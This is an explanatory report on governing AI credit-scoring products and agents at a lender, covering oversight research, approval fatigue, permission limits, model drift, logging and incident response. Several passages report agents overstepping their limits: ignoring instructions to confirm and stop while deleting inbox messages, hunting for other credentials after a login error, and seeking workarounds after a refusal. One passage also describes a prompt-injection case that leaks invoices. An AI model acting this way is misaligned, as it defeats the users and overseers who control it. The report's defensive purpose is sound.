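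1. These rules let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. The vast majority of research suggests that people can't reliably do this.
3. The condition therefore leaves the risk in place while making the algorithm look safe enough to adopt.
4. When something goes wrong, the agency and its vendor can blame the front-line worker, who becomes the moral crumple zone.

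The same thing could happen at the lender. An underwriter complains that the score treats self-employed people unfairly, and a manager replies that staff check every refusal. If nobody has measured how well they check, the reply ends the discussion and the supplier never does the £20,000 retraining that would have prevented most of the errors.

Some evidence counts against the second premise. In 2020, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied call screeners at an American child welfare agency, where a technical fault had made a risk-scoring tool display some wrong scores. The screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Unlike the participants in many laboratory experiments, they had other information about the families and experience of similar cases.

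Green also defines human oversight narrowly, as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. The research on single decisions doesn't cover the work of someone who studies a month of refusals and finds a pattern. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the EU AI Act, defends oversight on further grounds, including accountability and empathy. An applicant whose income fell while she cared for her father may reasonably want to explain this to a person, even if this doesn't change the lender's overall error rate. But the lender can't justify keeping an unfair score by offering her a sympathetic conversation.

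These replies weaken the claim that people can't oversee algorithms. They do less to answer Green's complaint, which also applies to Article 14, that lawmakers assume oversight works without asking for evidence. Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before adopting it. A private lender won't hold a public vote on its software, but its board could refuse to count human review as a safeguard until the chief risk officer has shown how many errors the reviewers catch and how many they create.

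### Reviewing an agent's actions

With the agent upgrade, a request that looks harmless may depend on a mistake made several steps earlier. The agent might attach another customer's bank statement to the file, then ask to send a routine refusal letter. The name, address and letter template would be correct, so the reviewer would notice the mistake only if the request showed where the stated income came from. Jenkins and colleagues add that a supervisor may see only the final output, while another company holds the logs of the earlier steps.

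Better displays can help with this. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from a simulated agent. Half of the requests were unsafe. In one scenario, a user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but hidden instructions in a supplier's note led it to copy the raw invoices into the report. The agent then asked permission to send the report to the auditor, who was an approved recipient.

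| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated in one sentence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

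Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. They also did better with the display in the last row than with the full log, but the difference in unsafe approvals could be due to chance. Reviewers also rejected more legitimate requests as the display improved. Wrongly rejecting an agent's request does less harm than wrongly rejecting a loan application, since the agent can often ask again. The rates may not carry over to real work, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe and reviewers have less reason to be suspicious.

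A fast agent soon leaves reviewers too little time to use such displays. If the lender's agent asked for approval five times per application, staff would face 2,400 requests a day. At 33 seconds each, these would take 22 hours to review, which is almost a full day's work for three people. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) suggests that a system that refers 500 actions a day to a person may be less safe than one that refers five, because by the three-hundredth routine request the reviewer is tired and ready to click "approve".

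### How often people say yes

Data from 2026 suggests that this is common. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of its programming agent's permission requests. By August the figure was 97%. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. But users rejected 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks. People seem more willing to object when they can see what the work is leading to, so the lender has good reason to review an agent's plan as well as its steps.

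Anthropic also ran a more direct test, in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent and one permission request in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. About 17% refused it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests. The company's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check its default, and the testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. People may be more careful with their own files. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous, and the decline over a session fits what other researchers describe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approvals as growing trust, because they may reflect habit, fatigue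 or pressure to keep moving.

Some users let AI agents act without asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do. New Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes. They have moved from approving each step to supervising the agent and stopping it when needed, which is reasonable as long as they are still watching and can undo the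 damage.

Setting rules in advance didn't protect people in Yan's experiment, though it should reduce the number of approval requests. In the experiment, 113 participants without a software background supervised 18 actions by a simulated assistant, seven of which exceeded the user's instructions. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with almost 60% for people who reviewed every action individually. Some of the rule-setting group were recruited later rather than randomly assigned, which weakens the comparison a little.

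Long spells of approving may also weaken the skill reviewers need. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, draw on decades of research into automation, including Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. They recommend deliberate pauses, rotating reviewers and regular practice without AI. Their position paper doesn't show how much these measures would improve the review of agents, but practice takes little enough time to be worth trying. An underwriter who decided ten applications a week without the product would spend a little over three hours on them, and the results would give the lender fresh cases for its tests.

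### Limits that don't rely on attention

Since reviewers' attention is limited, the lender should restrict what the agent can do unsupervised. Software outside the model has to enforce these restrictions, because the model may not follow instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. An agent without access to the delete function can't use that function to delete anything.

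The lender might set these limits:

| Action | Limit |
|---|---|
| Read an application and its bank statements | Allowed, for the applicant concerned only |
| Buy a credit report | Allowed, up to £2 per application and £1,000 a day |
| Ask an applicant for more documents | Allowed twice, then a person takes over |
| Refuse a self-employed or borderline applicant | A person decides first |
| Send any other refusal letter | Held until the next morning |
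| Delete records, or change its own permissions | Never |

The £1,000 spending ceiling leaves room for a normal day, when 480 reports would cost £960, but would stop the agent if it got stuck in a loop overnight and kept ordering reports. Holding the letters gives staff a few hours to reverse a refusal, so they don't have to approve each one. Anthropic says Claude Code similarly allows edits inside a project folder without a check because developers can review them afterwards and restore the earlier version.

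Narrow permissions don't prevent every problem. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* found that agents could stay within their permissions and still do more than the task required, and that when someone refused a request, agents looked for another way to do what they had asked to do. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent got a login error and began searching for other credentials to use. The lender should therefore keep passwords and unrelated customer files where the agent can't reach them, and stop the agent and investigate if its requests are repeatedly refused.

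An automated check can take over much of the routine approval, but it also needs supervision. In Anthropic's tests from March, its check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Later versions may do better, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. If the same supplier provides both the agent and the check, the lender has two opaque systems to test.

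With these limits, the agent would send a person about 19 self-employed refusals a day and some borderline cases, instead of 2,400 requests. A reviewer can read that many properly, but also needs a way to correct errors. The *Singapore Consensus* describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets a business choose between simple confirmation and handing control back to a person, who can change the details before the action goes ahead. If the lender's supplier offers only "approve" and "reject", a reviewer who spots a wrong income figure can block the letter but can't correct the figure, and the agent may repeat the mistake.

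## Keeping control after launch

The lender chose its tests, contract terms and review arrangements to suit the product it bought. A month later, the product may behave differently even though nobody at the lender has changed it.

### How a system changes when the deployer does nothing

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, a model behind ChatGPT. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Critics replied that the later version had often just added formatting marks around working code, so the study was better evidence of changed behaviour than of lost ability. The added marks would still have caused errors for a customer whose software ran the code automatically.

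In August 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems made its Claude models' answers worse, with no new version name to signal a change. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, one fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests from 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August, after a routine change to how the company spread work between servers. Customers who reached a wrong server tended to keep reaching it, so some had much worse service than these percentages suggest. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, and its privacy controls kept engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed. The company corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and took longer to extend the fix to every platform.

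The fault's reach also depended on the host. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud service but affected less than 0.0004% through Google's. Two lenders using the same model in August could therefore have been affected to quite different degrees.

A supplier's settings and hidden instructions can also change. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, its programming agent, and users complained that it had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive at the chipmaker AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a lower default setting for reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. That instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. A broader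 set of tests later found a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it. Companies using the models through the API were unaffected, so it matters whether a supplier has built on Claude Code or the API.

Developers also revise their filters, the automated checks that block or redirect some requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it weakened the model's help with building advanced AI without telling users when this happened. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the model's system card, which describes methods such as modifying the user's prompt. A user who got a bad answer couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or Anthropic had held it back. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company apologised within days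 and made the filter visible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.03% of developers were affected (Ready, 2026), and loan screening wasn't a target. But for those few days Anthropic was altering results in a way that no customer's log would have recorded.

Finally, the lender's supplier could move to a cheaper model or a different cloud host. The loan officers' screen would look exactly the same.

### What pinning costs

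Version pinning protects the lender from new models it hasn't tested. It would not have protected the lender from the faults of August 2025, and it doesn't cover system prompts or filters unless the supplier agrees to keep those unchanged too. Often the supplier can't, because the developer controls some of them.

Staying on an old version also means missing improvements. Suppose a new version reads irregular deposits properly and would cut wrong refusals from 100 a month to 60. If the lender takes five weeks to test it on new cases, it will wrongly refuse about 46 people who would have got loans under the new version. An urgent security fix is an even stronger reason not to wait.

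Pinned versions also expire. GitHub's Copilot programming assistant offers models from several developers. On 31 July, GitHub (2026) announced that it would drop six of them on 1 September. An earlier notice, *Upcoming deprecation of Opus 4.6 (fast)* (GitHub, 2026), gave customers 11 days. Both notice periods are shorter than the lender's five weeks, so the lender needs a faster test.

### Testing a change before accepting it

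The lender can keep the 300 representative applications from its first test, along with the underwriters' answers, and run them through every proposed version. Each run costs £600, at £2 per application, and takes no underwriting time because the answers are already recorded. The lender then compares the old and new versions' results case by case.

A few decisions will change by chance, as four of 200 did in the earlier test, so the lender should run the old version twice to see how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

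Next, the supplier can run both versions side by side for a week, with only the old one used for decisions. Scoring the week's 2,400 applications a second time costs £4,800. If the results differ for 3% of them, underwriters have 72 files to read, which takes 24 hours. This finds changes efficiently, but it can't find mistakes that both versions make.

The lender should write down beforehand what would make it reject the new version. For example, it might reject a version that wrongly refuses more self-employed people, even if wrong refusals fall overall.

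### Catching changes that nobody announces

A fixed test only helps if someone knows there is a reason to run it. Its cases also become less representative as the lender's customers change. The lender therefore draws 300 new applications every quarter and has its underwriters decide them as before.

Suppose the product's serious error rate has risen from 1% to 3%, or from 100 errors a month to 300. The expected number in the sample rises from three to nine, but the actual number varies, so the lender has to choose a level that triggers an alarm. If p is the error rate, the chance of seven or more errors in 300 independent cases is:

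P(X ≥ 7) = 1 − Σ C(300, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(300 − k), adding up k = 0 to 6

With p = 0.03 this comes to just under 80%, so the alarm would usually catch the change. With p = 0.01 it is about 3%, which is the rate of false alarms.

| Errors that trigger the alarm | Chance of catching a rise to 3% | Chance of a false alarm at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 95% | 18% |
| 7 or more | 80% | 3% |
| 9 or more | 55% | 0.4% |

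Seven is a reasonable compromise. With four tests a year, the lender has about a one in eight chance of at least one false alarm annually, so it might respond to a first alarm by sending refusals to staff and drawing a second sample. The test is much less likely to detect smaller changes. It would detect a rise to 2% only about 39% of the time, even though that rise means another 100 errors a month.

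Each fresh sample takes 200 hours of underwriting, so the lender can't repeat the test every week. If the error rate tripled the day after a test, the product would make 600 extra errors before the next test. The lender therefore has to watch outcomes between tests.

It normally refuses about 223 of the 480 applications it gets each day, and that number typically varies by about 11 by chance. If the extra 200 errors a month are all wrong refusals, they add only about ten a day, which nobody would notice. Over a month, they would amount to four times the normal monthly variation. Breaking the figures down by group reveals the problem sooner. If all the new errors affect self-employed people, weekly refusals in that group rise from about 288 to 336, an increase of more than four times the normal weekly variation.

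A jump like this is a good reason to run the fixed test that afternoon, though it doesn't prove that the product has changed. The lender may have advertised to a different kind of customer, for instance.

Complaints help explain a problem, but they are a poor measure of its size. Most people who are wrongly refused don't know that the decision was a mistake. If one in 50 of them complains, 200 extra wrong refusals a month produce four complaints, which may go to four different members of staff. Wrong approvals produce hardly any complaints, so the lender will see them only in its default figures, many months later.

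### What to log

A log should let someone who wasn't there work out how the lender reached a decision. The lender can record its own part, but several of the most useful fields have to come from other companies:

| Field | Who can provide it |
|---|---|
| The time, the application number and the exact data sent | Lender |
| The lender's cut-off and affordability rule that day | Lender |
| The score and reasons the product returned | Lender |
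| The product release, its settings and a hash of the supplier's instructions | Supplier only |
| The model and version that actually answered | Supplier only |
| Any filter refusal, its category and each further attempt | Supplier only |
| Documents the product looked up and, for an agent, every step | Supplier only |
| The developer's number for the request | Supplier only |
| The developer's hidden instructions and the server used | Developer only |
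| The reviewer, what they saw, their decision and their reason | Lender |
| The letter sent and any later correction | Lender |

The model that answered needs its own field because it may not be the one the supplier requested. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, explains that if a filter declines a request to certain Claude models, the service can retry it on another model. Suppliers can name up to three substitutes or let Anthropic choose. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation may go straight to the substitute, without a new refusal. Each response names the model that produced it, so the supplier can easily save the name, but the lender can get it only if the supplier does so.

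A refusal is also easy to overlook, because it arrives as a successful response with a special code, and a supplier that counts only error messages would miss it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* adds that the filters check files as well as typed requests, and that customers using the API have to set up any substitute model themselves. A self-employed security tester whose invoices mention breaking into networks could conceivably trigger a filter. If the supplier's software treated the empty answer as a low score, the tester would lose the loan and nobody at the lender could see why.

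The lender can check its logs by giving a colleague from another department the records of one refusal and asking them to explain the decision. If the colleague has to call the supplier to do so, the logs are missing a field.

### Handling an incident

Suppose the weekly figures show a jump in refusals of self-employed people. The lender should respond in this order:

1. **Stop.** The operations manager stops the product, holds any unsent letters and switches to the fallback. Waiting for proof would only produce more refusals.
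2. **Preserve the records.** The lender copies its logs and asks the supplier and developer to keep theirs. This is urgent, because some of the evidence may have a short life. GitHub (2026) told Copilot customers that Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs for Fable 5 for up to 30 days, and that other Claude models would continue under "zero data retention". That is good for privacy, but it means the lender or its supplier has to keep the inputs.
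3. **Notify.** The chief risk officer and the supplier need to know that day. A regulated lender has to tell the FCA promptly about serious harm to customers. If the product sent one applicant's bank statement to another, the lender normally has 72 hours to report the breach to the ICO.
4. **Find the cause.** The lender reruns some of the refused applications and checks its own rules and data. The supplier then runs the same applications with the previous system prompt, and after that with the previous model. If one of these changes makes the refusals disappear, it is probably the cause. If the results keep varying, the fault may lie in the developer's servers. One of the 2025 faults could spoil an answer and then leave the next answer to the same prompt untouched.
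5. **Put the decisions right.** Staff reconsider the affected applications, offer loans to people the product wrongly refused, and compensate them where appropriate.

The fourth step often stops at the first company that has no records. If the supplier didn't record which model answered, it can't tell whether a filter sent some applications to a substitute model. If the developer has retired the old version, nobody can run the comparison. Even a large intermediary may at first have little to tell its customers. On 30 July 2026, GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026) attributed a fault to "an upstream model provider" and promised a fuller analysis later. Copilot's customers couldn't look further up the chain.

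The lender can help applicants before it knows the cause, but it needs to know when the problem began. If the supplier logged a new system prompt eight working days ago, the lender has about 540 refusals of self-employed people to recheck, which takes 180 hours. If the supplier has no log of changes and the last clean test was 60 working days ago, the lender may have to recheck about 3,500, which takes nearly 1,200 hours. The lender could use its weekly refusal figures to narrow the period, but only if the fault was big enough to show up in them.

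If nobody finds the cause, the lender should record that, along with any information it couldn't get and which company couldn't supply it. The lender can still restart the product once the product passes the fixed test, with the incident's cases added. But staff should decide any refusal of a self-employed applicant until the figures have looked normal for several weeks, because an intermittent fault could otherwise return unnoticed.

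### The withdrawal of June 2026

A model can also become unavailable altogether. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to a small group of partners. Three days later, the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, but disagreed that this justified a recall.

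The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute to see when it would stop. The calls worked until 9:59pm, less than five hours after the order arrived, and then returned an error with an instruction to use an older model, Opus 4.8. GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot the same day. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

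Other Claude models stayed available, and few organisations can have depended on Fable 5 for important work because it was only three days old. A lender that tested new versions properly wouldn't have started using it yet. But an order like this could apply to an established model just as quickly, and no notice clause would protect a customer from it.

Customers who moved to Opus 4.8, the suggested substitute, also had some trouble. It failed about 10% of requests for roughly two hours on 16 June, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), a copy of the incident report with an added summary. Anthropic's *Elevated error rate across multiple models* (2026) records another fault a week later, which affected the company's API and products.

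Some intermediaries switched their customers to another model automatically. Cosmic, a content-management company, describes in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* how it moved every customer's AI agent from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 with no downtime. The agents stayed on Opus 4.8 after the withdrawal ended unless customers changed them back. Customers probably wanted the automatic switch for agents that write web pages, but a lender switched in the same way would have been making loan decisions with a model it might never have tested.

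The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. The cloud companies were to follow. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming. Some users soon complained of worse performance, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The model kept the same name, so a customer who checked only the version number would not have noticed that the service had changed.

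### What a working fallback needs

Suppose the lender's product had depended on a model that was unavailable for the same 19 days. Over the 12 working days in that period, 5,760 people would have applied for loans. Four spare underwriters could have decided 96 applications a day between them, leaving about 4,600 people waiting when the model came back.

The lender has several possible fallbacks, and each protects it against different failures:

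| Fallback | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Another model from the same developer | The loss of one model | A fault or order affecting the whole developer |
| Another developer's model | Trouble at the first developer | Trouble at the supplier or a shared cloud host |
| A simple scorecard on the lender's own computers | Trouble anywhere in the chain | It may misjudge people with unusual incomes |
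| Staff | Any failure of the AI | 480 applications a day need 20 people |

The same political events can affect a second developer. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. An older model already in wide use might be a better backup than another company's newest one.

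Each fallback model needs its own cut-off, because a score of 600 from one model may not mean the same as 600 from another. The lender should set the cut-off and run the fixed 300 cases on the fallback model long before it needs to switch. The supplier also has to arrange enough capacity, since other customers will be switching at the same time.

An automatic switch to another model may not cover the failure that occurs. Anthropic's built-in fallback works only when a safety filter declines a request. If the model is overloaded or the server fails, the supplier gets an error, and the same would presumably happen if the model were withdrawn. The supplier therefore has to write and test its own switch for those cases. The lender should decide beforehand whether the switch can happen automatically. It might let a tested substitute recommend approvals immediately but have staff decide refusals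 for the first day.

When a model returns after a withdrawal like June's, the lender should treat it as a new version and rerun the fixed test cases before using it.

None of this helps much if the supplier goes out of business, because its substitute models would also become unavailable. The lender would then need the scorecard and its own past records in a form it can read. It could rehearse this once a year by deciding one morning's 240 applications without the product and trying to open a month of exported logs without the supplier's software.
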